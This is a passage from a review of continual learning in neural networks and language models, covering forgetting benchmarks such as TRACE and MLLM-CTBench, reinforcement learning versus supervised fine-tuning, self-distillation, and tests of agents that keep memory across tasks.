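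Ebbinghaus's savings formula can't be applied directly, because the study doesn't measure how many examples each network needed the first time. As a rough calculation, a network that regained its full accuracy with five of CIFAR-100's 500 training images per class would have saved 99 per cent. This is an upper limit, since the recovery was not quite complete and the network may not have needed all 500 images originally. People who relearned nonsense syllables after a day saved about 30 per cent. The materials are too different for a direct comparison, but networks would clearly do better on a test of savings than they do on the forgetting score.

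Inamdar and colleagues also introduced a score for the speed of recovery. They plot the error against the number of examples, rescale the curve so that the worst error is 1 and the best is 0, and measure the area under it. A small area means that most of the improvement came from the first examples. Because of the rescaling, however, the score does not reflect the size of the improvement. A network that goes from 50 to 52 per cent accuracy after one example and then stops gets a better score than one that climbs steadily from 50 to 95 per cent. The score therefore needs to be reported with the accuracy reached.

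In the same tests, networks trained with EWC got steadily worse at learning future tasks from only ten examples as the sequence went on. Standard tests miss this loss, and so exaggerate progress, because they measure plasticity by accuracy straight after full training. That accuracy was nearly the same for all methods, since full training gave each one enough data to catch up.

### Knowledge that a system cannot use

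*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) argues that when a language model's performance falls, the model has often kept its knowledge but lost "task alignment", roughly the ability to apply that knowledge to the task in the required way. In controlled experiments with artificial data, the first training steps on a new task could disrupt this ability. Freezing the model's lowest layers reduced the damage considerably.

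Someone who needs a correct answer gets a wrong one whether the network has lost a skill permanently or could still recover it. Recovery requires labelled examples of the old task, so these must have been kept, and someone must notice that the skill is missing. The examples also show the network which task is coming, information that class-incremental tests do not provide. Inamdar and colleagues restored one task at a time and did not measure how each repair affected the other tasks.

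This reply is right about reliability, but it doesn't settle the comparison with people. The Korean adoptees could not use their Korean either, yet their faster relearning counts as evidence that something remained. Crediting people with hidden traces while judging networks only by their immediate answers exaggerates the gap. Both kinds of test are useful if people and networks take the same one. The distinction also affects the remedy, since a network that has kept its features may need only brief retraining, while one that has lost them has to learn the task again.

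### What researchers want instead of synthetic sequences

Twenty-three researchers attended the October 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Kanan and colleagues list among its main conclusions that continual learning with large pretrained models needs benchmarks that "go beyond synthetic task sequences". They suggest testing models that adapt to one user over time, interact with other models, improve themselves, or have to remove private or unsafe knowledge. These tests should also set realistic limits on computation.

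A working group called current benchmarks "often artificial and insufficient". Cost was another problem, because testing a large model for everything it might have forgotten can be more expensive than the fine-tuning that caused the forgetting. To save money, the group proposed shorter task sequences and even synthetic data, which make the benchmarks less realistic.

Some of the talks questioned the field's goal as well as its benchmarks. Timm Hess presented preliminary results in which training on data in sequence impaired learning itself, apart from any forgetting. If the results hold up, part of the gap between a continual learner and joint training comes from this impaired learning, and attributing the whole gap to forgetting overstates how much the model forgets. Kanan argued that minimising forgetting is the wrong goal, and that the field should maximise the skills a model keeps and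 its ability to learn new ones for a given amount of computation.

Martin Mundt pointed out that some knowledge ought to change. He described language models trained on books spanning 250 years, during which language and society changed so much that some of what the models learned early became outdated. Under the standard forgetting score, every old answer is treated as still correct, so a justified revision would count as a loss.

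## Language models trained on one task after another

In many image benchmarks, the network starts from random weights, so it has nothing to forget until it has learned its first task. A language model has already trained on a huge amount of text before the test begins. Fine-tuning it on a sequence of tasks can damage both what it learned earlier in the sequence and the general abilities it had at the start. Even if a method protects the earlier tasks almost completely, the model can still lose some of its general abilities.

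### TRACE: eight tasks and six older abilities

*TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that measures both kinds of loss. A chat model trains on eight tasks in turn, with 5,000 examples each. In the first of the two orders that *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) lists, the model starts by judging opinions in Chinese social media posts and classifying statements about US monetary policy. It then summarises council meetings, completes Python code, answers school science questions, solves two sets of arithmetic problems and simplifies German news articles. Recent papers still use the benchmark, for instance *SAE-FD* (2026).

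Average accuracy and backward transfer cover the eight tasks. For the older abilities, the experimenter gives the model $M$ general tests before the sequence and again after task $t$. If $G_{0,i}$ and $G_{t,i}$ are the two scores on test $i$, the mean change is

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(G_{t,i} - G_{0,i}\right)$$

The table shows these scores for two sizes of the Llama 2 chat model, with 7 and 13 billion weights. "Plain" means fine-tuning on one task after another without any method to reduce forgetting.

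| General test | 7B before | 7B plain | 7B replay | 13B before | 13B plain | 13B replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 46.6 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 54.6 | 41.9 | 47.7 |
| School maths | 26.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 43.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Reasoning | 40.2 | 30.1 | 36.6 | 49.7 | 19.5 | 36.5 |
| Questions in many languages | 23.5 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 27.7 | 32.3 | 32.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 70.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 81.5 | 82.1 | 82.5 |
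| Common sense | 76.2 | 76.5 | 75.3 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Mean change | | −2.6 | −2.3 | | −13.3 | −9.3 |

Both models lost nearly all their ability in school maths. (The paper's abstract gives the larger model's starting maths score as 28.8, not 43.1.) The smaller model's mean change was only −2.6 because a gain of 10 points on multilingual questions offset much of the loss in maths. Training on Chinese and German probably caused that gain.

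Replay worked well on the eight tasks, raising the smaller model's average score from 48.7 to 55.5 and its backward transfer from −8.3 to +2.6. But the separate maths score still fell to 3, even though the replayed material included some general instructions and answers.

The drop in maths scores is surprising because two of the eight training tasks are arithmetic. But the example answers in those tasks are bare numbers, and language models solve arithmetic problems better when they write out the steps. The reasoning score rose after the science task, whose answers include explanations, and fell after the others. When Wang and colleagues added written reasoning to the training answers, the smaller model's final maths score was 12.7 points higher than with plain training. The version trained with reasoning also saw fewer examples, which may have helped. Some of the loss therefore looks like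 the spurious forgetting described earlier. The model had stopped working step by step but hadn't necessarily lost its knowledge of maths.

### The method families compared on pictures and text

*MLLM-CTBench* (Guo, Hou et al., 2025) compares the main types of remedy for forgetting on models that accept both images and text. The seven tasks cover maths in words, maths with diagrams, art, economics, medicine, reading text in images, and science. The comparison includes model merging, which combines the copies of a model saved after each task into one set of weights.

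The table gives the average score after the last task and the mean change in score since training on each task, for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion weights and the stronger Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion. The mean includes the last task, whose change is usually counted as zero, so most of these losses are a seventh smaller than backward transfer as defined earlier.

| Method | LLaVA, final | LLaVA, change | Qwen, final | Qwen, change |
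|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 35.6 | −15.4 | 57.7 | −6.4 |
| EWC | 37.0 | −11.1 | 62.0 | −2.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 35.8 | −8.6 | 59.6 | −3.6 |
| Replay | 47.7 | −1.8 | 57.4 | −3.2 |
| Relational replay | 48.1 | −0.5 | 62.3 | −3.5 |
| L2P (added prompts) | 42.0 | −7.9 | 58.7 | −4.2 |
| Model merging | 40.6 | −7.4 | 59.3 | −4.8 |
| Joint training | 50.5 | | 69.1 | |

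Relational replay, a variant of replay that adjusts the balance between tasks, closes 84 per cent of the gap between plain and joint training with LLaVA, while EWC closes 9 per cent. With Qwen, relational replay closes 40 per cent and EWC 37 per cent, and ordinary replay ends slightly below plain training. The ranking of methods on one model therefore does little to predict their ranking on another.

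On average, EWC does much better with Qwen than it did on class-incremental images. One likely reason is that each task has its own standard instruction, which identifies the task to the model. Results still vary widely between tasks. After later training, Qwen's economics score rose by 10.6 points and its art score fell by 18.3.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to grade the written reasoning behind each answer. Under plain training, Qwen's reasoning score fell by 3.7 points and its answer score by 6.4. These drops are not on the same scale, because the grader gives partial credit while answers on several tasks are scored only as right or wrong, so the smaller drop may not mean that the reasoning lasted better.

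### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Guo and colleagues used GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same question. GRPO normally penalizes moving the model's output probabilities too far from those of a reference model.

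They ran Qwen through the seven tasks with each kind of training. The first column follows from their published scores.

| Training | Mean score just after each task | Mean score at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.2 | 55.9 | −6.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 46.8 | −1.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without the penalty | 59.9 | 49.2 | −10.7 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 62.1 | 59.7 | −2.4 |

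Reinforcement learning on its own lost the fewest points, partly because it had learned the least. The untrained model averaged 31.2, so a fairer comparison is the share of its gain over that score that each method lost. Supervised training lost about 20 per cent, reinforcement learning 11 per cent and the combination 8 per cent. (A summary column in the paper puts the combination's change at −1.2, but the scores for the individual tasks give an average change of −2.4.) Without the penalty, reinforcement learning lost 37 per cent of its gain.

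### Why a model's own answers disturb it less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then measured its older abilities on six unrelated tests. Both reinforcement learning and supervised training improved the new skill. The older scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training.

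Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, and the model currently gives A a probability of 40 per cent, B 10 per cent and wrong answers 50 per cent. Reinforcement learning samples from the model and strengthens whatever is right, so A and B grow in proportion, to 80 and 20 per cent. If the example answer in a supervised dataset is B, imitation pushes B towards 100 per cent. Both models now answer correctly, but the second has changed more. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this change:

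$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Here $p$ contains the old probabilities and $q$ the new ones. The divergence is $\log 2 = 0.69$ for reinforcement learning and $\log 10 = 2.30$ for imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct solution closest to the starting model. Real neural networks don't fully satisfy those assumptions.

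They tested the idea on a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and to sort digits into even and odd. For the digit task, any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so an image of a 2 had five correct answers. They then trained the network further on digits alone. The divergence on the digits, measured with $p$ and $q$ exchanged, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34 per cent, or 58 per cent when the changes were weighted by Fisher information, as in EWC.

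The network forgot less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the example labels that required the smallest divergence. The choice of target answers therefore matters more than the training algorithm. Reinforcement learning has an advantage because it trains on the model's own answers, which researchers call on-policy training.

The relationship is looser in language models, where the divergence accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but reported a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and loss. The results without an explicit penalty are harder to reconcile. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little forgetting, while Guo and colleagues saw more than with supervised training. The two studies used different models, and one trained on a single new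 task while the other trained on seven in a row. No experiment has isolated the cause of the difference.

### Self-distillation: using the model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which is often unavailable. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which needs only example answers. SDFT uses the same model as student and teacher. The student's input is a question, and the teacher's input also includes an example answer.

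1. The student writes its own answer.
2. At each token of that answer, the teacher computes its probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

The method relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its input without changing its weights. On a tool-use test, the model solved 42 per cent of the problems unaided and all of them with an example answer in its input. The teacher's probabilities also stayed closer to the original model's, with a divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised training. Training the student on the teacher's answers worked less well than training it on its own, so the student's own answers contribute to the benefit.

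Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions in sequence. With supervised training, each skill declined soon after the next stage began, but with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) the model learned each new skill and kept the earlier ones.

They also taught a model about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its original training data ended. An indirect question might be "Which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025?" The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

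| Training | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| On the text of the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised, on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 98 |
| No training, with the right article in the input | 91 | 100 |

SDFT uses about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised training and takes four times as long. It also depends on a capable teacher. It did worse than supervised training on a model with 3 billion weights, but beat it by four points at 7 billion weights and by seven at 14 billion. The models still lost some older abilities.

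A related method gave much worse results over a longer sequence. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested SDPO on maths, science, tool use and programming in turn. In SDPO, the teacher sees feedback on the student's answer. The maths score rose from 32.7 to 56.4 after the first stage, compared with 44.7 for GRPO. By the end it had fallen to 34.4, and the tool-use score was 9.9, down from 48.9 before any training. When the teacher followed the student more quickly, the model collapsed almost completely after the third stage. The model trained with GRPO finished above its starting score in every category.

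Both methods train on the model's own answers, so training on them is not enough to prevent forgetting. Wang and colleagues think the problem comes from treating every token as a target, because training then reinforces a quirk in the teacher's output many times, and the updated teacher passes it on again. *iSDFT* (2026) calls fully adopting the teacher's probabilities a "maximum-plasticity" choice and adjusts how strongly the teacher influences the student.

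### New domains, changed facts and gradual drift

A model that has to stay current must also replace some of its knowledge. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) compares eight ways of adapting one model with 8 billion weights. GEPA and ACE rewrite the model's instructions. Supervised training, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO change its weights. Cartridges and In-place TTT compress information into small added components or temporary weight changes.

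In the first test, the model learned tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA raised the financial score by almost 40 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Scores under the two compression methods changed little or fell.

The second test used versions of Wikipedia from four dates between November 2025 and February 2026. At each step, the weight-changing methods trained on 500 facts that had changed, and the researchers also tested facts that had stayed the same. They scored the two groups separately, which avoids the problem Mundt raised of counting a justified revision as forgetting. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how much an answer overlaps with the correct one.

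SDFT learned the changed facts poorly, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24, while its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO had the best balance among the methods that change weights, with an average gain of 1.6 points over the untrained model.

This result is compatible with SDFT's success with the 2025 disasters, because those facts were additions and did not conflict with anything the model had learned. Harrington and colleagues also modified the method by using the model saved after the previous stage as the teacher, which pulls the student back towards its earlier answers. The result is therefore stronger evidence against anchoring a model to an earlier version of itself than against SDFT in its original form.

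In the third test, the task stayed the same while the world changed. The model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. It trained on reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose from about 50 to 62 per cent, while GRPO's fell, probably because many of the rewards depend on luck. No method did best on all three tests. Anchoring helped when the model had to build up a weak pattern over years, but hindered it when particular facts had to change.

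### Updating a few memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) limit forgetting by changing very few weights at a time. Their model has a memory layer, a pool of a million slots that each hold a short list of trainable numbers. For each token, the layer adds up the contents of the slots that best match the input. Each update changes only the slots that the model uses heavily for the new material but seldom for ordinary text.

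To choose them, the program gives each slot $i$ a score:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

The count $c(i)$ is how often the current batch uses slot $i$. $B$ is a set of 1,000 batches of general text, and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 2 per cent of current use and appears in 900 of the general batches, which gives it a score of 0.002. Another accounts for 1 per cent but appears in only four general batches, so its score is 0.053. The program changes the second slot first, because fewer other abilities are likely to depend on it.

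Lin and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time. They measured lost knowledge with NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. The score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning of all weights, by 71 per cent with LoRA and by 11 per cent with sparse updates, which changed 500 memory slots per step. The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two. Updating every slot that the new facts used still caused catastrophic forgetting, so a memory layer is not enough without selecting which slots to update.

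The method resembles parameter isolation but needs no task labels. It doesn't permanently freeze old slots, so later facts can overwrite earlier ones. The main experiments used a model trained with a memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models and also reports little forgetting. Neither result shows what would happen after millions of facts, when new facts would need slots that earlier ones already use.

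### Lampinen's argument about scale and pretraining

Andrew Lampinen (2026) argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the field has concentrated on the wrong problem. Language models go through several stages of training on very different data, from general text to instructions to reinforcement learning. He reasons that this way of building models would not work if each stage badly damaged the results of the one before.

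Lampinen cites evidence that wider networks forget less, partly because updates for different tasks overlap less. Pretrained models also forget less than models trained from scratch, and the advantage grows with model size. He suggests that large models can preserve what they learn about rare patterns until the next example appears. He claims that scale, pretraining and standard precautions have greatly reduced interference, but not that it has disappeared.

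The benchmark results support the claim that pretraining reduces forgetting better than the claim that size does. Pretraining also helped the image models that were limited to one pass through the data, as prior knowledge had helped McRae and Hetherington's small network. In MLLM-CTBench, Qwen lost less than half as many points as LLaVA, although it has fewer than half as many weights. Guo and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to Qwen being the stronger model, but the two models were also trained with different settings.

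Direct comparisons of size are less favourable to larger models. In *RL's Razor*, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all lost older abilities as supervised training improved their chemistry answers. The larger ones started from a higher level, but the trade-off was the same. On TRACE, the 13-billion-weight Llama lost more general ability than the 7-billion-weight one. A higher starting point can't fully explain this, because the larger model finished with lower scores than the smaller one in factual knowledge, maths and reasoning. However, it forgot slightly less of the eight tasks it was trained on in sequence, with a backward transfer of −7.0 against the smaller model's −8.3.

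The argument from successful training stages is also weaker than it seems, because developers can mix old data into later stages, penalise large changes and check the abilities they care about. Lampinen counts some of these precautions in his favour, but they are remedies for interference, which suggests that interference still needs controlling. On TRACE, training on 40,000 examples without such precautions ruined a model's maths score. These comparisons only cover models with up to 14 billion weights, though, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that the behaviour of the largest models remains unknown, so Lampinen could still be right about those.

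### Learning that builds on earlier learning

Lampinen thinks the larger difference between language models and people is now in cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and may come to understand the earlier ones better. Language models have trained on far more tasks than any person, yet he finds they don't learn a new field as efficiently as that experience should allow. They can often learn a task from their current input, but there is no general method for making that learning last. He considers self-distillation a promising way to move it into the weights, and also sees promise in several kinds of memory stored outside them.

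The MLLM-CTBench results allow a rough check of whether earlier tasks help with later ones. If they do, Qwen should score higher on a task it learns after several others than a fresh copy trained on that task alone. Adding what Qwen later lost on a task to its final score gives its score just after training on that task.

| Task, in order | Trained alone | Just after its stage in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
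| Maths in words | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Art | 33.6 | 32.4 |
| Maths with diagrams | 71.6 | 71.8 |
| Economics | 91.3 | 92.1 |
| Medicine | 33.9 | 31.7 |
| Text in images | 64.4 | 45.8 |
| Science | 90.5 | 84.1 |

Earlier training did not raise the score on any of the six later tasks by even one point, and it lowered the score on reading text in images by 18.6 points. Forgetting can't explain these differences, because each task was scored right after the model trained on it. Training Qwen on all seven tasks together also raised its scores by only about one point, on average, over training on each task separately.

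This is only weak evidence for Lampinen's view, because Guo and colleagues chose tasks from clearly different fields, and a person would not expect studying art to help them read charts. In Holton's planet experiment, people transferred a rule when the next task shared it. A fair test would use lessons that build on one another, as in a mathematics course, and measure how quickly people and models learn each new one.

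## Tests of AI agents that learn while in use

Developers fix the weights of most deployed AI assistants before release, so anything an assistant learns from a user stays in its input or in written notes that it can look up later. Because this learning can't overwrite the weights, tests measure whether earlier experience makes the system better at later work. It often does, but the benefit is uneven, and stored experience sometimes makes a system worse.

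### Where a system keeps its experience

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the system keeps what it learns:

- In-context learning (CL1): information builds up in the model's input during a session and disappears when the session ends.
- Storage-based learning (CL2): the system writes to an external store, such as a file of notes, and can read it in later sessions.
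- Parameter-based learning (CL3): the system's weights or other parameters change after release.

Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for a cake recipe. A system at the first level can avoid nuts if both messages are in the same conversation. A system at the second level can still avoid them a month later, if it saved a note about the allergy and retrieves it. A frozen system has none of these mechanisms, so it answers the recipe request without taking the allergy into account.

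The levels can be combined, and the first two are already common in commercial products. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions and one-off fine-tuning because a person decides to make those changes. They also point out that copies of the same system diverge as they interact with different users, so a test before release covers only their initial state.

The tests below cover the first two levels. They use agents, which are systems where a language model acts through tools such as a command line or a database. The program around the model, called the harness, runs the tools and manages the model's input.

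### Measuring what experience adds

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six long tasks, each a sequence of related problems. Every task has regularities that a model can't know from its training but can discover while working through the problems. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used. An agent that knows where to look might need one query and score 0.93, while one that must rediscover the layout might need three and score 0.80.

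After question 20, the database changes. Electronics prices appear in a new column while the old column keeps outdated values, and one table is renamed and loses some rows, so notes from the first half are now partly wrong. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep relying on early, incorrect assumptions even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

A high score alone wouldn't show learning, since a strong model might do well on every problem without any memory. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once keeping its experience and once erasing it between problems. The difference is the gain. To compare tasks with different scales, they divide it by the largest gain that system could have made:

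$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{kept}} - \bar r_{\text{erased}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{erased}}}$$

If a system averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0, the normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25 per cent.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the whole history of the task in its input, scored highest of the twelve systems, at 25.4 per cent. The table breaks down this result by task, using the published rewards.

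| Task | Problems | What experience can reveal | Normalised gain, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates of products in three furniture shops | 71 |
| Database questions | 40 | Layout of the tables and formats of the data | 25 |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Channels in use, including those silent at the moment | 24 |
| Software repair | 19 | Structure and conventions of two code libraries | 23 |
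| Disease studies | 20 | Factors that predict survival across five studies | 7 |
| Poker | 120 | Fixed habits of three types of opponent | 3 |

Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the total, and without it the average would be 16 per cent. In that task, the agent sees one shop's figures for one year at a time, but its files carry over between problems, so an agent that saves the figures can fit its forecasts to several years of data from all three shops. Much of the gain may therefore come from storing more data, as it did for networks with large replay buffers.

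The result covers five models released between December 2025 and April 2026: GPT-5.4, two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and two Gemini models (3 Flash and 3.1 Pro). The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still lists the same twelve systems, although the company's leaderboards for other tests include much newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The gains listed there differ somewhat from the paper's. The highest is 24.1 per cent, which Sonnet 4.6 reaches both with its full history and inside Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

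No human scores exist yet, so 25.4 per cent cannot be read as a quarter of what a person would learn. Snorkel AI says it is still working on human baselines for some of the tasks. In at least some tasks, no learner could reach the maximum score. A perfect score in radio monitoring requires listing all 13 channels from the first scan, but about eight of them hardly transmit until later. A perfect score on the database task requires answering every question without a single query. Even a person with an excellent memory would therefore score below 100 per cent, though how far below is unknown.

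### Full histories and written notes

Keeping the whole history in the input is the simplest form of memory. Asawa and colleagues compared it with systems that select from the history or summarise it. One system gives the model a notepad to rewrite after each turn. Mem0 extracts short memories automatically and retrieves the ten that seem most relevant at each step. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after every problem. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keep one long conversation and condense it as it grows. The table shows normalised gain in per cent, and a dash means there was no test.

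| Memory | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1 | 25.4 | 6.2 |
| Notepad | 7.8 | 18.2 | 9.4 |
| Mem0 | 20.2 | – | – |
| ACE | 8.6 | – | – |
| Codex or Claude Code | 14.6 | 23.9 | – |

Giving a model its full history worked better than most of the dedicated systems that used the same model, but Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4, and the notepad beat it with Gemini. Some of these differences are well within the margin of error, which is ±9.1 points for GPT-5.4 with its full history. ACE was the most expensive system, at about $63 for a full run, compared with $18 for GPT-5.4 with its full history.

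Retaining experience can make an agent perform worse. In the poker task, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (a standard betting unit) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 when it had a notepad. The opponents changed several times during the task, so the model may have wrongly applied lessons about one opponent to the next, although the published scores don't show the cause.

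Written memory does better in other tests. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models through 346 rounds of work spread over simulated days, and every model scored higher with each form of memory than with none. Adding a separate memory system to a harness that already had its own was less reliable and lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. Together with the results above, this suggests that having some memory usually helps, but making it more elaborate often adds little.

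These tests hardly reach the limits of the simplest method, which is to keep the full history in the model's input. Their sequences are tens of problems long, or 120 short hands of poker. Over years of use, an assistant's history would eventually fill any input, and before that it would make the assistant slow and expensive to run. The finding that this method performs best therefore applies to short periods of use.

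### Old knowledge and new variants

Asawa and colleagues also split the gain into a part for stability and a part for plasticity. Each task consists of stretches, such as the database before and after the migration. On the first problem of a stretch, the system has only its older experience to go on, so any gain there counts as stability. Gains on the remaining problems count as plasticity, because the system has had feedback on the new conditions. If $f$ is the share of problems that open a stretch, and $g_{\text{first}}$ and $g_{\text{rest}}$ are the average raw gains on the two kinds of problem, then

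$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{f\,g_{\text{first}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{erased}}} + \frac{(1-f)\,g_{\text{rest}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{erased}}}$$

Suppose the system with scores of 0.40 and 0.55 faced 20 problems, four of which were the first in a new stretch. If it gained an average of 0.05 on those four and 0.175 on the other 16, stability contributes 1.7 points to the normalised gain and plasticity contributes 23.3.

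By this measure, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and the systems given their full histories adapted fastest. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its full history, showed almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

This is a narrower idea of stability than the one used for image networks. It rests on very few problems. In the database task, it uses only two of the 40, and one of those is the first question, before the agent has any experience to use. It also mostly measures whether old knowledge helps under new conditions, which is closer to transfer. Poker comes nearest to a direct test of retention because two of the opponents return after an absence, and an agent that remembered them should do better at once.

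Two transcripts show that agents can go wrong even when nothing is missing from the record. In the sales task, an agent decided from one round of feedback that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales for five years. After the next round, it let the latest feedback outweigh everything it had seen before and forecast growth of about 16 per cent a year for the same product. In the disease task, another agent had seen the relevant patient variables in earlier studies. When a new study did not include them, the agent decided that 28 patient groups belonged to some other study and gave them all the same survival estimate.

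### When earlier work can be reused

Experience can help an agent only if later problems have something in common with earlier ones. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, tested this with two kinds of task sequence. In compositional streams, later tasks are designed to reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while naive streams are not built to ensure this overlap. The tasks include programming, research questions and language reasoning. The agents' weights stay fixed throughout.

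Shu and colleagues also built their own memory system, MemProbe, which stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable experiences. The table shows programming accuracy in per cent, from Wizwand's leaderboard of published results, *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*. ReAct, a standard method that alternates reasoning and action, appears to be the version without memory, and it scores the same in both streams.

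| Method | Compositional stream | Naive stream |
|---|---|---|
| MemProbe | 66.7 | 43.1 |
| ExpRAG | 62.5 | 39.6 |
| ReAct | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Mem0 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| AWM | 39.6 | 44.5 |

When problems have reusable parts, the best memory design adds 22 points, which would be a normalised gain of about 40 per cent by the formula above. Without reusable parts, none of the memory designs beats ReAct, and some do worse. A test built from unrelated problems would therefore make even a good memory design look useless.

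MemProbe's success and the poor showing of dedicated memory systems in Continual Learning Bench rest on different comparisons. ReAct starts each task with nothing, whereas the strongest rival to the memory systems in Asawa and colleagues' test keeps everything. Mem0 gained 20 per cent in that test when they compared it with a system whose experience they erased. Both benchmarks show that the benefit of memory depends heavily on its design and on the kind of task, and that a poor match can leave an agent worse off than one with no memory.

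Newer models show one kind of benefit from learning while in use. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sequences of three to five related problems in machine learning and forecasting, usually with 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from problem to problem, and the other started each one afresh.

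After a quarter of the time, copies of the agents with experience led copies without it by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with experience. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished with slightly lower scores with experience than without. Part of the early lead comes from the scoring, because an agent has zero points until it submits its first valid solution, and agents with experience submitted one sooner, by 8.6 minutes in the case of Sonnet 4.6.

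Experience reduced the time the agents needed to reach a given level, which resembles the savings that Ebbinghaus measured. But his savings came from relearning the same list, while the agents worked on new problems. The result also depends on the time limit. With a ten-minute limit, the agents would have seemed to learn a great deal from experience, and with several hours they might have seemed to learn nothing.

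### Five-level ladders of professional work

The largest of these tests is *Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026), which more than 50 professionals helped to write. It has 120 tasks from 89 occupations, and each task is a sequence of five linked assignments. In one task, an engineer's team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes in newer versions, uses the list to explain a faulty counter, and adapts the fixes to the old design. It then prepares a security review and writes a notice of known faults for customers.

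To reach the next level, an agent must satisfy every item on the current level's checklist, which averages 27 items. Levels the agent never reaches count as failures. The team tested 17 combinations of model and harness, keeping the model weights fixed and letting each harness carry its notes from one ladder of levels to the next.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, passing 42.2 per cent of the 600 levels. In a second run, agents that failed a level were told which part of the checklist they had failed and could try once more. Opus 5 then passed 47.7 per cent and completed 28 of the 120 ladders. The median improvement across all combinations was 5.3 points.

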